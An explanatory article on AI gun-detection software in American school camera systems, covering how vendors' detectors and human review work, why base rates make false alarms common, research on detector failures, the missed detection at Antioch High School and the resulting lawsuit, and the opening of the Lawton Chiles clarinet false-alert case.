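# AI gun detection on school cameras: false alarms and armed police responses

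## How schools use cameras to look for guns

AI gun detection is software that searches security camera video for firearms and sends an alert when it finds an object that resembles one. Many American schools run it on cameras they already own. A person normally checks the image before anyone calls the police, who may then arrive expecting an armed attacker. The flagged object is sometimes harmless. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) reported that a Florida middle school locked down because the software mistook a clarinet for a gun, two months after officers in Baltimore County, Maryland, handcuffed a student who had been holding a bag of chips.

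Different vendors ran the systems in those two cases. Omnilert, a company in Leesburg, Virginia, supplies Baltimore County with a product named Gun Detect. ZeroEyes, a company founded by former Navy SEALs and headquartered near Philadelphia, supplies the Florida district.

### What the software detects

This software can detect a gun only if the camera can see it, so it cannot find one in a backpack or under a jacket. The Maryland Center for School Safety, a state agency, put camera software in a separate category from walk-through scanners and gunshot detectors in its *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025). Walk-through scanners use electromagnetic fields and can pick up hidden metal, while gunshot detectors respond to the sound and flash of a shot. Legislators and reporters often call all three "weapons detection", although they fail in different ways.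 The center added that no system in any category identifies weapons with 100% accuracy and that a person must therefore check every alert.

Omnilert's software locates a human body, searches for a firearm near it, and then tracks both through successive frames to establish whether someone is brandishing a gun, according to the company's *AI Gun Detection Technology*. ZeroEyes's software starts by detecting motion, according to the technology news site Technical.ly. It then takes ten frames a second from the camera and runs them through a model that determines whether a gun is present. Both companies trained their models on pictures that people had labeled, adjusting the software until its output matched the labels. ZeroEyes says it used a million images, while Omnilert says it prefers fewer images with more careful labels.

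Both vendors also say that their products do not identify people. ZeroEyes describes its software as "incapable of facial recognition", and Omnilert says that its software locates bodies without regard to color or gender. These claims do not address what happens to the images. An alert has to include an image of the person holding the object so that someone can check it. In a press release that Law Officer published as *Brazosport Independent School District Selects ZeroEyes A.I.-Based Gun Detection Platform* (2023), ZeroEyes said that its AI does not receive, store or share images "of any kind", but also described how the company sends responders a picture of the shooter. The Maryland center noted that, under federal privacy law, footage becomes part of a student's education record once it relates directly to that student and the school keeps it for an official purpose such as discipline.

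The range of objects that these systems detect is growing. ZeroEyes described its system in a 2026 brochure as built "to detect guns only", but that April SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on new features that also cover knives.

### How many schools use it

Blad (2026) reported in *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* that no federal agency tracks schools' use of AI detection, so most of the available totals come from the companies that sell it.

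Omnilert says more than 600 schools in 50 districts use its system, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, November 2026). Its customers include Nashville and Uvalde, Texas. Baltimore County was its largest school deployment, and the largest of any visual gun detection system in the country, when Campus Security Today published *Sarasota County Schools Selects Omnilert Gun Detect to Enhance Safety, Security Efforts* (2024). That article put the county's camera count at 7,500. Baltimore County Public Schools wrote in its *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) that it had "over 7,000" cameras and that every school had had the system since spring 2024. A state inspector general later counted 9,500, according to The Baltimore Banner. The highest figure is more than a third above the lowest, so any error rate per camera depends on which count is used.

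By its own count, ZeroEyes was in more than 30 states in February 2023, and a spokesperson told The Washington Post in December 2025 that it was in 48. In January 2026 ZeroEyes (2026) announced that it had passed 1,000 confirmed gun detections since 2023 and had customers at "thousands of locations". These figures are not limited to schools, because the locations include hospitals, shops, transit systems and government buildings.

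*See Which Safety Technologies Schools Are Betting On* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports the results of an independent survey by the EdWeek Research Center. In spring 2026, 25% of the district leaders and principals who answered said their districts or schools used AI camera monitoring to detect threats or fights. The question was not limited to guns, and only 157 people were eligible to answer it, so sampling error alone is about seven percentage points either way. Maryland's figures are firmer because all 24 of its school districts replied to the state center in 2025. Four used AI video analysis to look for weapons, and six more were considering it.

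Cost partly explains schools' interest in camera software. Maryland districts told the center that the software cost about $3,000 per school to install and $100 to $300 per camera each year, and districts usually equipped only some of their cameras. A walk-through scanner with AI cost about $100,000, and each lane needed at least two staff. Public money and legislation are also encouraging adoption. Pennsylvania's crime commission gave ZeroEyes a $2 million grant to deploy its product in school districts, and in March 2026 Blad found lawmakers in at least three states considering bills that would require weapons detection at every public school. A 2024 Kansas bill would have funded only products already in use in at least 30 states. Jason Stoddard, a Maryland school security director, called that condition "probably the most egregious thing" he had read in legislation (Fortune, 2024).

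### The case for the technology

Vendors argue that a camera that picks up a drawn gun in a parking lot could give a school time to lock its doors. A gunshot detector reports an attack that has already begun, and recorded video helps only with the investigation afterwards. ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo said in the Fortune article that the aim is to "get that gun before that trigger's squeezed". ZeroEyes says that its alerts can reach police and school staff as quickly as three to five seconds after detection. Omnilert connects its detector to an emergency notification system, so that one confirmation can lock doors, sound alarms and call the police.

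Police and school officials have also argued that no guard can watch hundreds of screens all day. Wade Nichols, the police chief of the Brazosport school district in Texas, said in the 2023 press release that he no longer had to worry about whether security specialists were analyzing the camera feeds as they should. He said that before the district bought the system, he would have had to direct officers to an attack by radio, losing minutes.

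There is some evidence, besides ZeroEyes's own count, that the systems find real weapons. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, cited one district whose system identified six real firearms. A Baltimore County councilman said that the school system and the police had shown him cases in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes. These reports do not establish how many attacks the alerts prevented. The Maryland center, which considered all kinds of weapon detection systems, wrote that "no definitive research" shows they reduce incidents.

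The figure of three to five seconds is a best case, measured from the moment of detection. It leaves out the time before a camera has a clear view of the gun and the time officers need to reach the building. If an attacker keeps a pistol hidden until firing, the software has almost nothing to detect before the first shot. The argument for the software is much stronger when an attacker walks across open ground with a rifle.

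### From a video frame to armed officers

Software called a detector first examines a frame, a single still picture from the camera's stream. It draws a box, called a detection, around any object that resembles a firearm.

The detector also gives each detection a confidence score, usually a number between 0 and 1 or a percentage. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the object is a gun only if nine in ten objects with that score in that school's own video are guns. Where guns almost never appear, most objects that score 0.9 may be something else.

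The system then sends any object that scores above a set threshold to a person for review. A higher threshold screens out more phones and umbrellas, but also some real guns, especially small or distant ones. Kenneth Trump, a school safety consultant in Ohio, described the same trade-off to Blad for weapon detectors in general, saying that schools can reduce false alarms by turning down the sensitivity, but risk missing weapons. Alaimo told The Washington Post that the superintendents and police chiefs he sells to want the alert if the reviewer has "a fraction of a doubt".

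A reviewer who works for the vendor then looks at the picture. At ZeroEyes this happens in an operations center with round-the-clock staff, many of them military and police veterans. An image appears with a green box around the suspected gun, and the reviewer enlarges it and either presses a "dispatch" button or marks a false positive. According to ZeroEyes, reviewers can verify the image in under one second. In *Real-Time Human Verification for Emerging Security Threats*, Omnilert says customers can choose to use its own monitoring centers, the district's security center, a team of school staff, or another monitoring firm. Every reviewer receives the full frame, a close-up of the object, a short video clip and a map. In Maryland, district staff usually check the images, and monitoring by the vendor is an optional extra. Some schools' alerts may therefore never go through a vendor's reviewer.

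ZeroEyes has claimed on one version of a web page that "Human verification ensures zero false positives", but another version has "minimizes" in place of "ensures zero". Only the weaker claim is consistent with the clarinet incident, because company staff reviewed the image before sending the alert.

After the company reviewer, a school reviewer checks the alert. The school reviewer is a district safety official with authority to confirm or cancel it. "Cancellation" refers to both the decision that an alert needs no response and the message about that decision sent to everyone who received the alert.

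Finally, a dispatcher at a 911 center or police station takes the report and assigns officers to it. ZeroEyes says it supplies the camera's location, the time and the boxed image, and that 911 centers can open these in a web application. An officer who hears the report over a radio has only the dispatcher's description.

Districts differ in who may notify the police of an alert. In Baltimore County's written procedure, the Department of School Safety validates or cancels each alert and notifies the police only after validating it. Principals and other staff receive the same alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes". ZeroEyes's standard arrangement doesn't wait for the district to validate an alert. Once a company reviewer verifies a suspected gun, the alert goes to the school and, through the local 911 center, to the police, so a school official may learn of it at the same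 moment as the dispatcher. Omnilert's software can also notify designated police officers directly, and a customer that uses team verification can let several employees confirm a threat and call the police with one tap.

Mandatory review by the school adds a delay that could matter in a real attack, and it works only if the reviewer is available, including in the evening or at a weekend game. Direct notification avoids the delay but removes the one reviewer likely to know that it is a dress-up day or that the band is rehearsing. Sending the alert to many people for information means that any of them could call the police after seeing a picture of an apparent gun.

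### Errors at each stage

"False positive" can refer to a mistake at any step in this process. A false detection occurs when the software marks something other than a gun as a gun, before anyone has reviewed the image. A reviewer can check it in a moment. If it passes the company's review and reaches a school or the police, it becomes a false alert, which may set off a lockdown. A mistaken dispatch occurs when police are sent to a false alert, and this is the error that can end with an officer pointing a weapon at a child. The opposite error is a missed gun, a real firearm that the system does not report.

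Two measures describe how often these errors occur. Precision is the share of detections or alerts at a specified stage that involve a real gun, and recall is the share of real guns that the system reports.

precision = real guns reported ÷ (real guns reported + false reports)

recall = real guns reported ÷ (real guns reported + missed guns)

Any precision figure has to be reported with the review stage it describes, because reviewers throw out many false detections and precision should rise after each review. If a detector produced 100 detections and one was a gun, precision would be 1%. If reviewers then discarded 95 of the 99 false detections and kept the gun, precision among the alerts would be 20%, so a vendor and a critic could correctly quote different figures for the same system.

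Recall is harder to measure because a missed gun leaves no entry in the alert log, and the school learns of it only if someone finds the weapon or fires it. ZeroEyes's 1,000 confirmed detections therefore can't establish its recall, which also depends on how many guns the system missed. Measuring recall requires a planned test in which someone carries guns or replicas past the cameras and counts the misses.

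Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often a real gun appears in the video. ZeroEyes says it processes 36,000 frames a second. That comes to 3.1 billion a day, which agrees with the figure of over three billion images daily in an Intel product description. A thousand confirmed guns in about three years is roughly one a day, or about one for every three billion images. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the company has grown over that period and one gun can appear in many images. With real guns this rare, false detections will outnumber them even if the software very rarely makes a mistake.

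### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented, except the number of cameras, which is close to Baltimore County's own figure. Suppose a district runs the software on 7,000 cameras for 10 hours a day and examines one frame a second.

7,000 cameras × 10 hours × 3,600 seconds = 252 million frames a day

Suppose also that a real gun appears on camera once in a 180-day school year, and that the detector always registers it as one detection. The table shows the result for several rates of false detection, before any human review.

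| False detections per frame | False detections per day | Per school year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 252 | 45,360 | 0.002% |
| 1 in 10 million | 25 | 4,536 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100 million | 2.5 | 454 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 45 billion | 0.006 | 1 | 50% |

A detector that wrongly flags one frame in a million would send a reviewer 252 false detections a day. At one error in 100 million frames, it would still produce about two and a half false detections a day, and the single real gun would be one of 455 detections in the year. An unreviewed detection would have an even chance of being a real gun only if the detector made no more than one mistake in about 45 billion frames.

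The algebra shows why. Let b be the base rate per frame, r the recall, and f the share of frames without a gun in which the detector marks one anyway. Then:

precision = rb ÷ (rb + f(1 − b))

When b is much smaller than f, precision is close to rb ÷ f. Recall cannot rise above 1, so even perfect recall does little for precision. Precision depends mainly on how the false detection rate compares with the rarity of guns, so the practical way to improve it is to lower the false detection rate. A vendor's demonstration in which an employee walks past the camera with a rifle shows almost nothing about precision in a school, because the base rate in the demonstration is close to one.

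The calculation wrongly treats frames as independent trials. Neighboring frames are nearly identical, so a detector that mistakes a shiny object in a student's hand for a gun in one frame will probably do the same in the next. A student who sits holding the object for 30 seconds appears in 30 frames. The 454 false detections in the table could therefore come from 454 different objects spread over the year, or from about 15 objects that each stayed in view for half a minute. The rate per frame is the same in both cases, but the reviewer's workload is very different.

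The same dependence weakens a common safeguard, the rule that two frames in a row must be marked. Real errors come in runs, so the rule removes brief errors but leaves persistent ones. If errors in separate frames were independent, it would turn one error in a million into one in a trillion. The dependence also affects recall. Technical.ly described ZeroEyes's ten frames a second as ten "opportunities per second to find a gun". Ten chances of 50% would give a success rate of 99.9% if they were independent, but a gun that is too far from the camera in one frame is also too far away in the other nine.

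A company can also easily make its false alarm rate per frame look low. Processing ten frames a second instead of one gives it ten times as many frames to divide by, and video of an empty corridor adds many frames with little in them that could be mistaken for a gun.

Counting separate incidents per camera-hour avoids most of these problems. An incident is one object, however many frames contain it, and a camera-hour is one camera running for one hour. The district in the example accumulates 70,000 camera-hours a day, or 12.6 million in a school year. If its 454 false detections were all separate objects, it would have one incident for every 28,000 camera-hours. If they were really 15 objects, it would have one for every 840,000. A safety director can divide the district's own yearly camera-hours by either figure to estimate how many times a year someone will have to decide whether a child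 is holding a gun. The figure is more informative if it covers only the hours when people are in the building.

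## Why detectors mistake objects for guns and miss real ones: research tests and the Antioch shooting

The number of harmless objects a detector flags depends largely on the pictures its developers trained it on and how much of each object the camera records. University researchers have published their training data, test results and failures in some detail, so their detectors are the best public evidence of how this kind of software fails. Schools buy different products, which may perform better or worse.

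### How developers train a detector

Training starts with photographs in which people have drawn a box around every gun. The detector is a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers run a photograph through it, compare its boxes with the ones people drew, and calculate a "loss", a number that rises with the size of the disagreement. They then change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat this many thousands of times. The aim is to minimize the average over all N photographs:

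average loss = (1 ÷ N) × (loss on photograph 1 + … + loss on photograph N)

Few researchers have enough gun pictures to train a network from scratch. In *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning*, Olmos, Tabik and Herrera (2017) started with a network already trained to sort about 1.28 million photographs into 1,000 everyday categories. It could already detect edges and colors, so they needed only a few thousand more pictures to adapt it to guns.

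A trained detector has to find the object as well as name it. YOLO ("you only look once"), a popular family of detectors, divides each frame into a grid. Das, Amini and Wu explain in *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Videos* (2025) that the software proposes a fixed number of boxes with confidence scores for each cell, then keeps the highest-scoring box where several overlap.

A detector can lower its training loss by learning any visual pattern that separates the labeled guns from everything else in the training pictures, even an accidental one, because the loss doesn't define what a gun is. Olmos and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained detectors on several sets of pictures and tested each detector on 304 pictures with a pistol and 304 without.

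| Training pictures | Pistols found, of 304 | False detections on gun-free pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of weapons, mostly from catalogs and advertisements | 32 | 191 |
| Pistols, plus hands holding phones, pens and other objects | 98 | 11 |
| Pistols and other objects, in 28 categories | 85 | 5 |
| Pistols and other objects, in 102 categories | 97 | 6 |
| Pistols in varied scenes, with a different detector design | 304 | 57 |

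The first training set grouped pistols with rifles, grenades and tanks, and the resulting software was nearly useless. Restricting the task to pistols and adding pictures of hands holding harmless objects cut the false detections from 191 to 11. Most of those 11 occurred because the pistols in the training pictures usually appeared against a white background, and the network had learned to treat the white as part of the pistol.

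The last version found every pistol, but it also wrongly flagged 57 of the gun-free pictures, nearly one in five. A detector with that error rate would be unusable on live school video without further checks.

Developers still use harmless objects in training. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a weapon detector trained partly on a collection of pictures of six categories of objects, only two of which are weapons. Pictures of the other four have no weapon labels, so training penalizes any detection in them. This method can correct only for objects in the training pictures. Band instruments, theater props and sports equipment are common in schools, but a collection of general street and shop scenes may have few of them.

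### Why security video is difficult

The gun in a security video is often tiny. Yellapragada, Li and colleagues (2023) gathered frames for *CCTV-Gun* from recordings of real robberies and shootings. The frames were only 320 by 240 pixels, and handguns in them averaged 16 pixels in size, compared with 79 for people. The shooter's hand often covered the grip, leaving only the barrel visible, a thin rectangle with almost no texture that looks much like a phone seen from the side.

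Modern school cameras record far more pixels than that, but the software may not use them all. Mandal, Patra and Mahant (2026), in *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning*, resized every training picture to 640 by 640 pixels, which limits the computing needed. In footage of staged attacks that Yellapragada and colleagues also used, frames were 1,920 pixels wide and handguns averaged 47 pixels. Shrinking those frames to 640 pixels wide would reduce the average handgun to about 16 pixels, no more than in the old crime footage. Some systems avoid this by examining a frame in pieces or zooming in on people, which takes more computing.

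Light and movement also cause detectors to miss guns. A fast-moving pistol blurs, and a shiny one may look bright in one frame and dark in the next. Cameras compress video to save storage and network capacity, which tends to discard fine detail. In film clips, most of the pistols that Olmos and colleagues' software missed were in dark or low-contrast frames, in the background, or moving fast.

Ruiz-Santaquiteria, Velasco-Mata and colleagues (2020), in *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance*, measured two of these effects with altered copies of the same 300 test pictures. They scored each detector by average precision, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds into one number from 0 to 100. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps enough with the correct one. A standard YOLO detector scored 61.4 on the original pictures, 51.9 on darkened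 copies, and 46.9 on copies with everything in view shrunk to half size to imitate distance.

There is less public evidence about commercial systems. Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting* reported that the National Urban Security Technology Laboratory, a federal laboratory, questioned in 2023 whether ZeroEyes could work without high-quality images. The evaluators also complained that the company had not given them accuracy data.

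### How a hand position can turn an object into a gun

People hold phones and keys much as they hold pistols. If the object is only a few pixels wide, the arm and hand may provide more information than the object, so researchers have tried to use them.

Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues built software that located 25 points on each person's body, such as the neck, elbows and wrists, and cut out the area around each hand. One version analyzed only the hand area, while another also used a stick figure of the person's posture. Adding posture raised average precision from 79.1 to 83.9 on pictures from shooting-practice videos and helped to find pistols that a hand almost completely covered.

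Adding posture also led to more false detections. The published percentages imply that the version with posture found 249 of 297 handguns, compared with 219 for the version without it, but made 22 false detections instead of 6. In one picture, a person's stance and the object in their right hand together caused a false detection, while the version that ignored posture judged every hand correctly.

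This makes sense given the training pictures, which came from clips of a man posing with a handgun, videos of shooting practice and the video game *Watch Dogs 2*. In those pictures, a person in a shooting stance was nearly always holding a gun. In a school, a student might raise both hands in front of their chest to open a bag, take a photograph or imitate a film. The researchers warned that phones, keys and wallets could be an important source of errors in real use, and left the problem for later work. Their test pictures contained about one handgun each, so the 22 false detections are a poor guide to how many there would be on an ordinary school day.

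Something similar seems to have happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, where a bag of chips triggered an alert. Matthews reported that the state's inspector general for education attributed the alert to the student's hand movements and the bag's position and reflectiveness. Other mistakes depend more on shape. According to Musa's 2025 CNN report, *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union said such systems have mistaken broomsticks for rifles.

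### Scores fall sharply on unfamiliar cameras

A detector can score well on pictures that resemble its training set and fail on others. Yellapragada and colleagues designed their benchmark, a shared set of test pictures, to measure this. They combined 7,767 images from three collections: staged crimes on many cameras, a mock attack on three cameras, and the real robberies and shootings. They first tested five kinds of detectors on held-back pictures from the same collection each had trained on. Then they trained the detectors on two collections and tested them on the third. The table gives the lowest and highest average precision for handguns.

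| Test footage | Trained on the same collection | Trained only on the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Staged crimes | 86.8 to 91.7 | 47.8 to 61.2 |
| Mock attack | 36.5 to 48.9 | 15.9 to 27.3 |
| Real robberies and shootings | 43.4 to 57.4 | 3.7 to 11.7 |

The bottom right figures are the most worrying for a school. Developers can stage any number of attacks, but real attacks are rare and vary widely. The detectors trained only on staged attacks mostly failed on real ones. They even detected people poorly, scoring between 16.0 and 64.4, compared with at least 86.5 when trained on the crime footage. The drop therefore reflects the poor, unfamiliar video as well as the difficulty of recognizing a gun.

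These numbers don't apply directly to current products, because the crime recordings had much lower resolution than a typical new school camera and the vendors have far larger training sets. The pattern is still relevant, and it also appeared in the body-position experiment. On 300 pictures from unfamiliar cameras, the version that used posture scored 34.7 and the version without it scored 24.7, each less than half its score on the shooting-practice videos.

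Additional training on suitable footage helps. When Yellapragada and colleagues further trained the detectors from the staged scenes on real crime footage, their scores rose to between 32.2 and 56.7. But in four of the five cases, a detector scored higher when it was trained on general photographs and then on the crime footage, without the staged scenes, and in the fifth case the scores were equal. More gun pictures do not always make a detector better, and a school cannot judge from a vendor's total of training images how the software will perform on its own cameras.

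The benchmark is much weaker as a test of false detections. Only 19 of the 1,616 real crime frames contain no handgun, whereas nearly every frame from a school has none. The benchmark does include some images of people holding objects that resemble guns. On 29 such images from the staged crimes, the best detector's score fell from 91.7 to 73.8.

### Waiting for several frames

Many false detections last only a moment, so a system can check that the object still looks like a gun before raising an alarm. In 2017, Olmos and colleagues proposed sounding an alarm only after detections in five successive frames. They tested this rule on 30 scenes, mostly from films such as *Pulp Fiction*, and the alarm sounded in 27.

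That result is better than the frame-by-frame figures suggest. Across the seven videos the scenes came from, the detector found between 11% and 60% of the pistols visible in individual frames. An alarm requires detections in only five frames in a row, so the detector can miss a pistol in most frames and still report it. The researchers had also picked scenes in which a person could clearly see the pistol. Since every scene contained a pistol, the 27 successes don't measure how many false alarms the rule would prevent.

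The average delay of 0.2 seconds is about the length of five frames of ordinary video, but the detector needed roughly 0.19 seconds to process each large image. On the hardware of the time, a live system would therefore have taken closer to a second, which would still be fast enough to be useful.

In *MULTICAST* (2021), Olmos, Pérez-Hernández and colleagues developed the idea into a three-step system. A detector searches the whole frame. If it marks something, a detector of another type examines a close-up of that area. Once the close-up check has confirmed a gun in five consecutive frames, another network predicts the object's next position from its recent path. If the main detector loses the object, the system searches the predicted area for up to five more frames. This can recover a gun that an arm has briefly covered.

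The researchers recorded ten short videos with two home security cameras. Five showed a handgun, and five showed situations that might cause a false alarm. A system that needed only a single detection to sound the alarm went off in all five gun videos and in four of the other five. MULTICAST sounded no false alarms, but it missed the gun in one video.

The paper describes this as an 80% reduction in false alarms, because the share of gun-free videos with an alarm fell from 80% to zero. With only five such videos, one more mistake would have changed the result by 20 percentage points. The comparison also favored MULTICAST, since the other system had to sound the alarm at the first marked frame. Still, the result illustrates the tradeoff well enough, as MULTICAST raised four fewer false alarms but missed one more gun.

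Waiting for more frames helps less when the detector keeps making the same mistake. In other videos, MULTICAST's main detector repeatedly marked a drinking glass and a phone as guns. More frames of the same phone might have changed nothing, but the close-up check rejected both objects. A second detector with a different design can catch such mistakes, although both of MULTICAST's detectors were trained on the same gun pictures and may make some of the same mistakes.

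Guns in real crime footage remained difficult to detect. In a video of a jewelry store robbery, the best version of MULTICAST correctly marked a handgun 26 times and missed one 109 times. It also made 33 false detections.

### Newer detectors and a second opinion from a language model

Published work from 2025 and 2026 uses newer networks, but it does not show that detectors now work reliably on unfamiliar cameras. Das and colleagues found that several existing networks for recognizing actions in video, such as walking and jumping, performed poorly at finding guns. They attributed this to the small size of the guns and a shortage of labeled video. Their own method first sorts whole clips into "Gun" and "No-Gun", then looks for the gun's location only in the "Gun" clips. They report significant gains in accuracy and speed. A weakness of this design is that it does not check "No-Gun" clips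 again, so it misses any real gun in a mislabeled clip.

In 2026, Mandal and colleagues reported an average precision of 91.9 for guns with a detector that was a student project in India. This nearly matches the best score on staged crimes in the 2023 benchmark. Like that score, it doesn't show how the detector would perform on a new camera, because the 1,588 test images apparently came from the same pool as the training images. Across guns, knives and blunt objects, the detector's precision was 86% and its recall was 76%.

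The larger change is the use of vision-language models, which can analyze pictures and answer written questions about them. A detector still searches every frame, since it is fast and takes little computing power. When it marks something, the vision-language model analyzes a few seconds of video to assess what the person is doing. In principle it could recognize that a student is eating, which a gun detector cannot output.

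Mandal and colleagues included such a step. Their system saves about five seconds of video around a detection, and the language model screens a few frames before writing a longer report on anything suspicious. They measured only the detector, so the benefit of the second step is unknown. *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for shops, where the model must distinguish reaching for a phone from hiding merchandise. Checking each clip would take half a second to three seconds. The paper tested the language model alone and left a trial of the complete system in real stores for later.

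*Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about the second opinion. The researchers had several such models classify surveillance clips as normal or abnormal, and the models strongly favored "normal". They were usually right when they reported something abnormal, but they missed so many abnormal events that the researchers described a "recall collapse".

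A model with that habit would be very good at canceling false detections, and would cancel real guns as well. The losses multiply. If a detector reports 90% of visible guns and the language model accepts 80% of those, the two together report 72%:

0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72

Yao and colleagues did not test guns, and their models had to find a problem without a detector pointing to an object. A close-up and a specific question might produce much better answers, and newer models may be less biased toward "normal". A vendor that adds a language model could show how well it works in its product by reporting the shares of false detections and of real guns that the model removes.

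### Choosing a threshold

Every detector needs a threshold, and no threshold can prevent both false alarms and missed guns unless every real gun scores higher than every harmless object. The scores below are invented.

| Object in view | Confidence score | Sent for review at 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle in an open parking lot | 0.97 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shiny snack bag in a raised hand | 0.91 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
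| Pistol close to the camera | 0.88 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phone at arm's length | 0.76 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Folded black umbrella | 0.64 | Yes | No | No |
| Pistol half covered by a hand | 0.58 | Yes | No | No |
| Cordless drill | 0.52 | Yes | No | No |
| Pistol at the end of a long hallway | 0.31 | No | No | No |

At a threshold of 0.5, reviewers see three of the four guns and all four harmless objects. Raising it to 0.7 removes one gun and two false detections. At 0.9, reviewers see only the rifle and the snack bag, so the system misses three of the four guns and still makes a false detection. A school that raised its threshold after a false alert might miss several real guns before the system stopped flagging the object that caused the alert.

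The table has as many guns as harmless objects, so a low threshold seems to add few false alarms for each extra gun it detects. Guns are much rarer in schools, where lowering the threshold may add one gun and several hundred harmless objects to the review queue each year. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how carefully people review them.

Researchers have set very different thresholds. Olmos and colleagues used values between 0.7 and 0.9 for their film clips in 2017. MULTICAST used only 0.1 for its main detector and 0.3 for the close-up check, since it had later steps to remove mistakes. Thresholds can't be compared across products because each network produces scores on its own scale, so 0.9 in one system may be less strict than 0.6 in another.

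A school district in Utica, New York, had the same problem with a walk-through scanner from Evolv. After the scanner missed a knife that a student later used in a stabbing, the district increased its sensitivity. The Federal Trade Commission said that this doubled the false alarm rate, Gizmodo reported. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better training or a better camera can reduce both.

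### The shooting at Antioch High School

On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then himself. Antonyous Henin, 17, was shot in the arm and survived. Henin later told WPLN News, a Nashville public radio newsroom, that he had noticed the shooter at lunch, thought he needed support and decided to help him, not knowing he had a gun.

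The school's Omnilert gun detection software sent no alert before the shooting. The district had approved a two-year contract for about $1 million in March 2023 and had the system in all its schools by February 2024, according to Musa.

The district and the company explained the missed detection differently. Sean Braisted, a district spokesman, said the shooter was too far from the cameras for the software to get an accurate reading. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said the gun was not visible and the software had not malfunctioned. Omnilert later told WPLN News that the district had chosen to run the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, including one in the cafeteria that was pointing at another part of the room. The company believed the shooter had kept the gun hidden until he began firing.

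Who could have prevented the miss depends on which account is right. If the gun was in the picture but too small, the detector failed as the research on distant handguns would predict, and a better network or a sharper camera might have found it. If the gun was outside the picture, no detector could have found it, and the problem was the choice and direction of the cameras. The video from the cafeteria camera should settle this, but neither explanation came with footage that outsiders could check.

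The system did send alerts later that day, including one from the same cafeteria camera, after police officers arrived with their guns drawn. Omnilert presents this as proof that the system was "fully functional". The alerts are good evidence that the camera, the software and the alert system were working by then, and they make a general breakdown unlikely. They don't show that the software could have recognized the student's pistol from where he stood, because officers searching a building often hold their weapons in front of them for minutes at a time, possibly much nearer the camera.

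Camera coverage limits what any detector can achieve. The share of all visible guns that a school's system reports is roughly:

share reported = share that appear on a monitored camera × share of those that the detector recognizes

Suppose a gun comes into view at one random camera, the software runs on a quarter of the cameras, and it recognizes 90% of the guns that appear on those cameras. The system would report 0.25 × 0.90, or about 23%, of such guns. An attacker who walks through the building with a rifle would pass several cameras and be much more likely to be detected than one who draws a pistol and fires in the same spot, which gives the system only one chance. A vendor's count of customer schools does not show how much of each building its software covers.

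Even a perfectly placed camera might have made little difference at Antioch. Fraser told CNN that the system usually starts an emergency response less than 20 seconds after detecting a gun. If the student drew the pistol only as he began to shoot, that response would have started after the first shots. An alert could still have directed the police to the scene and perhaps warned people elsewhere in the school. Marlow went further, saying that such systems have "zero chance of actually preventing a school shooting". Braisted argued that Omnilert would have sent an alert in the 2023 shooting at the Covenant School, also in Nashville, because the attacker there carried a weapon openly, though nobody can test that claim.

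The district kept the software and added it to more cameras. It also bought Evolv scanners, which can find some hidden weapons.

### The injured student's lawsuit

Henin sued Omnilert and System Integrations, the Tennessee company that installed the system, on May 1, 2026. According to the Nashville television station WTVF, he accuses Omnilert of selling a defective product, negligently misrepresenting it, and violating Tennessee's consumer protection law. He accuses System Integrations of negligence in installing, configuring, testing and maintaining the system. He is seeking compensation, triple damages under the consumer law, legal fees and a jury trial.

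Much of the complaint concerns advertising. It alleges that Omnilert promised to detect firearms "before a shot is fired" and to "turn passive cameras into life-saving tools". It also alleges that after the shooting the company removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" and "saves lives" from its website and added a warning that the system could produce false alerts. Timothy Pastore, a lawyer writing in Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026), wrote that a jury might not hear about these edits. Courts generally do not admit evidence of later improvements to prove liability, because admitting it would discourage companies from making them.

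Pastore thought the failure-to-warn claim might have the widest consequences. Even if the software worked exactly as designed, Omnilert could lose on this claim if Henin shows that the company did not adequately tell the district how much the system depends on lighting, distance and camera position. Omnilert's main public defense has been that the district decided which cameras would run the software. That may help against the defective-design claim, but it raises the question of what the company and its installer told the district about leaving three-quarters of the cameras without the software.

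After the complaint was filed, WPLN News reported that Omnilert had not yet answered it in court. The allegations remained unproven in November 2026, according to Matthews.

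## Human reviewers who approved a clarinet: Lawton Chiles Middle School, 2025

In 2025, ZeroEyes's software flagged a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. A company reviewer looked at the picture, and the alert still went to the police. At Antioch High School earlier that year, the software had given no one an image to check before the shooting. Vendors present human review as the remedy for false detections, so the Lawton Chiles case raises the question of how much a reviewer can be expected to catch in a quick look at a picture.

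### The alert and the search

On the morning of December 9, 2025, a student walked down a school hallway in camouflage and a tactical vest, carrying a clarinet. It was a Christmas-themed dress-up day, and he had come as a military character from the film *Red One*. According to the police report quoted by The Washington Post, the alert described a man with a "suspected weapon" held "in the position of a shouldered rifle".

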